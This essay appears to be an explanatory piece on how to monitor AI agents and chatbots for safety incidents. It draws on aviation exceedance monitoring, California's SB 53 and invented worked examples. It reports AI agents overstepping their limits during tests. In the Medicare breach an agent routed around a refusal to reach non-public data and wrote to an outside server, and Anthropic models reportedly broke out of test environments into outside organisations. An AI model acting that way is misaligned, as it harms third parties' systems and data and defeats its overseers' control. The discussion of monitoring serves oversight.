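OpenAI had logs of the Medicare incident, but its security team found it in a retrospective review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs", according to Information Age. This is like an airline recording every flight but examining the data only after another aircraft has crashed.

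The volume of runs makes review difficult, but software can narrow down what people need to check. Suppose a developer has two billion runs and its software flags one in 100,000. Checking those 20,000 runs at ten minutes each would take about 3,300 hours, or roughly a month for a team of 20. If the software flagged one run in 1,000, the same team would need more than eight years. Like airlines, developers would have to spend much of their effort getting rid of false alarms.

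If a business runs an agent on its own computers, the developer may have logs of only the text that passes through the model, or no logs at all. The business then has to do the monitoring itself, as an airline does.

**Limits.** SB 53 requires a large developer to publish a framework that explains the thresholds it uses to decide whether a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk. The law does not require limits on what a model does on a particular occasion, which are the kind needed to detect an exceedance. But a developer can be fined for not following its own framework, so any such limits it chose to include would become enforceable.

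**A count of use.** A developer can count its runs, conversations and users more easily than a car maker can collect mileage. Choosing a count that reflects the risk is much harder.

**A route to correction.** A developer can withdraw a model, retrain it or restrict its access for everyone at once, but other organisations have to make some corrections. OpenAI could change its agent, but only Services Australia could repair the portal, and the agency could not start until somebody told it about the problem.

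SB 53 already requires large developers to send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models, normally every three months. These summaries would be a convenient place for monthly counts of agent runs and exceedances, but the law doesn't require such counts.

OpenAI has asked for a stronger duty. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* reports that, in a post in late August 2026, the company said SB 53 should require developers to monitor models in training or evaluation for conduct that could bypass an outside party's security and compromise its confidential information. The Medicare breach would probably fit that description. OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by the time of the post, but the company had not yet reported it to Australia. A duty to monitor would also need deadlines for examining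 the logs and for telling those affected.

The emphasis on training and evaluation is sensible. The Medicare and Hugging Face incidents both began in tests, and Engadget reports that models made by Anthropic, a rival developer, also broke out of test environments and entered three outside organisations. A programme that covered only products in public use would have missed all of these. Internal tests are also the easiest place to start, because the developer runs the agent, owns the logs and can set the limits itself. They mostly don't involve customers' private conversations, which make monitoring a public service more delicate.

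Employees, like pilots, can report what the software misses. SB 53 protects staff whose job is to manage the risk of critical safety incidents if they report a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law. LawAI notes that companies providing evaluations are not protected. This gap is significant because many of the known incidents happened during tests.

### Why chatbots are harder to monitor

A chatbot has no equivalent of a vehicle's operational design domain. SB 53 defines the models it covers as designed for "generality of output" and adaptable to a wide range of tasks. Developers must publish a model's intended uses and any general restrictions on use, but an intended use such as "answering questions and helping with writing" excludes very little. A restriction such as "do not use this model to plan a crime" mainly limits the user's behavior and doesn't identify the conditions in which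 the model's answers are reliable.

The harm also tends to happen where the system can't record it. Suppose a chatbot tells someone to take twice the safe dose of a medicine. The conversation looks ordinary. The person may ignore the advice, check it with a pharmacist, or become ill two days later and never mention the chatbot. A vehicle's sensors can usually detect a collision, but nothing in the chatbot's log changes when the person becomes ill. Software could compare the dose with a medical reference, but most advice has no such reference.

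A developer that found the harmful answers would still have to decide what to divide their number by to get a rate. Language models process text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In the invented example below, a new version of a chatbot gives answers twice as long but makes the same number of harmful mistakes as the old one.

| | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 10 million | 10 million |
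| Average length | 500 tokens | 1,000 tokens |
| Conversations with a harmful answer | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Rate per million conversations | 100 | 100 |
| Rate per million tokens | 0.2 | 0.1 |

Measured by tokens, the chatbot seems to have become twice as safe because it produces more text. The rate per conversation can also change when the answers haven't. If a redesign of the app led people to continue old conversations instead of starting new ones, the number of conversations might halve, which would double the rate.

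Miles are an imperfect measure too, but a vehicle can hit something on almost any mile, while a chatbot asked for a birthday poem has no opportunity to recommend the wrong dose. A better measure would count only the conversations where the error could occur, just as investigators asked Waymo how often its taxis encountered stopped school buses. If 100,000 of the 10 million conversations were about medicines and 50 of those contained a dangerous dose, the rate would be one in 2,000 instead of one in 200,000.

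That requires software that can recognise a conversation about medicines, and small errors matter because other conversations far outnumber these. If the software wrongly labelled just 1 percent of the remaining 9.9 million as medical, it would add 99,000 conversations to the count and roughly halve the measured rate. Monitoring of this kind could still help with a few well-defined dangers, but it could not summarise a chatbot's overall safety the way crashes per million miles summarise a fleet's.

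### An agent's scope as its domain

A company that gives an agent a job can state which systems it may open, what it may do in each, which data it may use and how much it may spend. This written scope is much closer to an ODD than a chatbot's list of intended uses. The software can then apply the same kind of test as for a vehicle:

exceedance = agent running AND (system not on the list OR action not allowed in that system OR amount above the limit OR ...)

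AI agents are easier to monitor than vehicles in one respect. A vehicle that fails to detect a pedestrian leaves no record of the pedestrian. An agent has to send a request to open a file or make a payment, and separate software can record that request whether or not the model has interpreted the situation correctly. The log must be stored where the agent can't edit it.

The software can block an action as well as count it. A company should do both, because an agent that tries to open the payroll system 50 times and is blocked each time has caused no damage but still needs attention.

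The Medicare case shows how carefully someone would have to write the limits. A natural scope for that research task would be "read public statistics on government websites". The portal was a normal place to find them, so a list of permitted websites would have included it. The agent also worked through the portal's public interface, so a log of destinations alone would have shown nothing unusual. A rule forbidding the agent from writing anything to an outside server could have caught the problem. So could a rule that flagged any attempt to get information by a different route after a system had refused to provide it.

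The limit on refusals might have flagged the run even earlier, since the agent had already failed to get non-public data from another agency. But it would also produce many false alarms, because websites refuse requests for routine reasons such as an expired page. Australian ministers concluded that the agent's contacts with three other sites were entirely normal. An analyst who saw only a list of refusals might have dismissed the important one along with the rest.

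### An invented agent that handles invoices

Suppose a company uses an agent to process its suppliers' invoices. The agent is allowed to read the invoice mailbox and the purchase orders, and to draft payments of up to $5,000 to approved suppliers. It is not allowed to change suppliers' records or use any other system. In March it handles 40,000 invoices, each of which counts as one task.

| Limit | Exceedances in March |
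|---|---|
| Tried to open a system not on the list | 12 |
| Tried a forbidden action, such as changing a supplier's record | 60 |
| Drafted a payment above $5,000 | 8 |
| Tried another route after a refusal | 4 |
| Total | 84 |

The 84 exceedances came from 70 tasks, because some tasks had more than one. The rate of tasks with an exceedance is 70 ÷ 40, or 1.75 per thousand.

At the start of April the developer updates the model. That month the agent handles 50,000 invoices, and 130 have an exceedance, or 2.6 per thousand. If the underlying rate had stayed the same, chance would produce a difference this large less than 1 percent of the time. The company might conclude that the update made the agent worse.

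First, it should check whether the work changed. Suppose foreign invoices are more confusing than domestic ones and had 13 exceedances per thousand in March, compared with 0.5 for domestic invoices.

| | Domestic invoices | Foreign invoices | Tasks with an exceedance |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | 36,000 | 4,000 | 18 + 52 = 70 |
| April | 41,600 | 8,400 | about 21 + 109 = 130 |

If foreign invoices rose from 10 percent of the work to about 17 percent, they would account for the whole increase, and the update would have made no difference. The company can work this out because it knows what each task was. It would still want to know why foreign invoices cause so much trouble. The agent may be trying to correct suppliers' addresses that are in an unfamiliar format.

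Suppose a criminal sends a forged invoice for $4,900 in the name of an approved supplier, with new bank details. The agent reads it, finds a matching purchase order and drafts the payment. It has used only permitted systems and stayed under the limit, so the log records the task as completed without errors. The company learns of the fraud weeks later, when the real supplier asks to be paid.

This is like a taxi that drives badly inside its ODD. The company could add a test for invoices with changed bank details, as an airline adds a test after finding a new problem, but only after somebody reported the loss. Another agent might split a $9,000 invoice into two payments of $4,500. Each payment is within the limit, so the software would need to add up payments for the same purchase order to detect the split. Exceedance monitoring can detect when an agent breaks its written rules, but the company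 still depends on complaints to learn about harm that the rules don't cover.

A rise in small exceedances also might not warn of a serious incident. The attempts to change suppliers' records may be clumsy and harmless, and have little to do with what makes an agent break into a server. It is similarly uncertain whether hard braking by automated vehicles predicts crashes. A developer could test the connection by checking whether the kinds of task with many blocked attempts also have more serious incidents, but it would need enough serious incidents to compare.

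One company may also see too few events to recognise a pattern. If 500 businesses use the same model and each sees its agent try a strange route around a refusal once a year, they may all dismiss it. The developer, or an intermediary like the one that pools airline data, would see 500 similar cases.

### Can the counts be used to rank developers?

If developers published exceedance rates, people would use them to rank the developers, as journalists did with California's disengagement reports. In *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation*, Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026) argue that this is a mistake, because data that companies collect to satisfy a regulator or find faults are not automatically valid for comparing systems. Their main example is automated driving.

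One proposal is an "evaluation contract", a statement of the assumptions that a comparison depends on. The evaluator starts with the claim and works out what evidence it needs, instead of starting with the available data. The contract addresses five mismatches between data and claims. The table applies them to the claim that one agent is safer than another because it leaves its scope less often.

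| Mismatch | Example from vehicles | Question about the two agents |
|---|---|---|
| Construct: the event is not the quality people care about | A nervous test driver's takeover | Does staying in scope mean that the agent is safe? |
| Exposure: the counts lack a suitable measure of activity | Crash totals without mileage | Are the rates per task, per action or per opportunity? |
| Domain: the conditions differ | Suburbs and city centres | Are the tasks equally hard and the scopes equally strict? |
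| Capture: the data collection differs | Cars with and without telemetry | Do both companies log blocked attempts? |
| Governance: an interested party controls the evidence | Waymo supplies its own mileage | Who holds the logs, and who chose the comparison? |

A ranking of companies by exceedance rate could depend entirely on how strict their scopes are. Suppose two companies use the same agent for the same 10,000 research tasks. One allows any public website, and the other allows only 20. If the agent opens a public website that isn't on the list of 20 during 300 of the tasks, the stricter company reports 30 exceedances per thousand tasks and the other reports none. Publishing these figures would reward companies for writing vague scopes.

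The history of vehicle reporting mostly supports Lin and colleagues. In the IIHS study, counting every contact in the federal files would have made Waymo look more dangerous than human drivers, although it had far fewer crashes of the kind people normally report to the police.

But the same study shows that compliance data can support a comparison once researchers add mileage and remove the minor contacts. Lin and colleagues allow for this, since they object only to using the data without checking that it fits the claim. That argument is hard to dispute, and its practical value depends on whether the contract would improve real studies.

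A contract would help with some of these disagreements but would not settle all of them. A contract for Tesla's quarterly figures would have had to state which roads the miles came from, making the difference between freeways and city streets obvious. For San Francisco, the size of Waymo's advantage depends heavily on whether the human drivers used for comparison come from the whole urban area or only the county. A contract could easily specify either group, and readers would know why the two results differ, but they would still have to decide which comparison is fairer.

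Lin and colleagues present no new data and say that more research is needed on whether the contract would work in other fields. For agents, the hardest item is likely to be the domain, because two businesses rarely give their agents the same work. Giving agents identical tasks and an identical scope in a controlled test would be a fairer way to rank them, and Lin and colleagues also see a continuing role for such benchmarks. Logs from real use would still be useful for tracking one agent over time, which is how airlines mostly use their own exceedances.

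The contract is most useful before an agent starts work. Lin and colleagues point out that a company may be unable to recover exposure or failure data that it didn't collect from the start. The company in the invoice example could explain its April figures only because it had recorded which invoices were foreign.

### Medical and cyber reporting as alternatives

Aviation may be the wrong model for much of this. The Medicare breach was a computer intrusion, and the portal's owners most needed to hear about it. Reporting modelled on cybersecurity would focus on telling the affected organisation quickly, with enough technical detail to fix the weakness. Flight data monitoring has no equivalent step, because an airline that detects a fast landing approach rarely has to warn another organisation of an intrusion.

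For agents that enter other people's systems, this is the better model for the first few days. It is also easier to introduce, since many organisations already have security staff and a way to receive warnings. But having a channel is not enough. In the Medicare case, OpenAI wrote to an address that Services Australia provides for tip-offs from the public, and nobody at the agency noticed the email for almost 36 hours. ITPro reports that Albanese called this way of notifying government unacceptable. Developers and governments could agree on a direct contact in advance. New York's law already requires large developers to name three contacts for official inquiries.

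Cyber reporting still depends on somebody noticing an event. It would not have led OpenAI to search its logs in June, and it can't show whether the number of intrusions per thousand tasks is rising.

Medicine is a closer comparison for chatbots. Like a drug's side effect, harm from a bad answer may appear days later in one person and have several possible causes. The person harmed, or their doctor, is more likely to notice it than the developer. A reporting system would therefore have to accept unproven suspicions from the public and look for clusters, such as twenty people who became ill after similar advice about the same medicine. It would miss many cases and could not be used to calculate a reliable rate of harm, because nobody would know what share of cases people had reported.

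California has part of such a system. Under SB 53, anyone can report a critical safety incident to the Office of Emergency Services, which must review developers' reports and may review those from the public. But if a patient took the wrong dose on a chatbot's advice, that generally would not count as a critical safety incident, because one person's illness is far below the law's threshold for a catastrophe and the developer had not lost control of the model.
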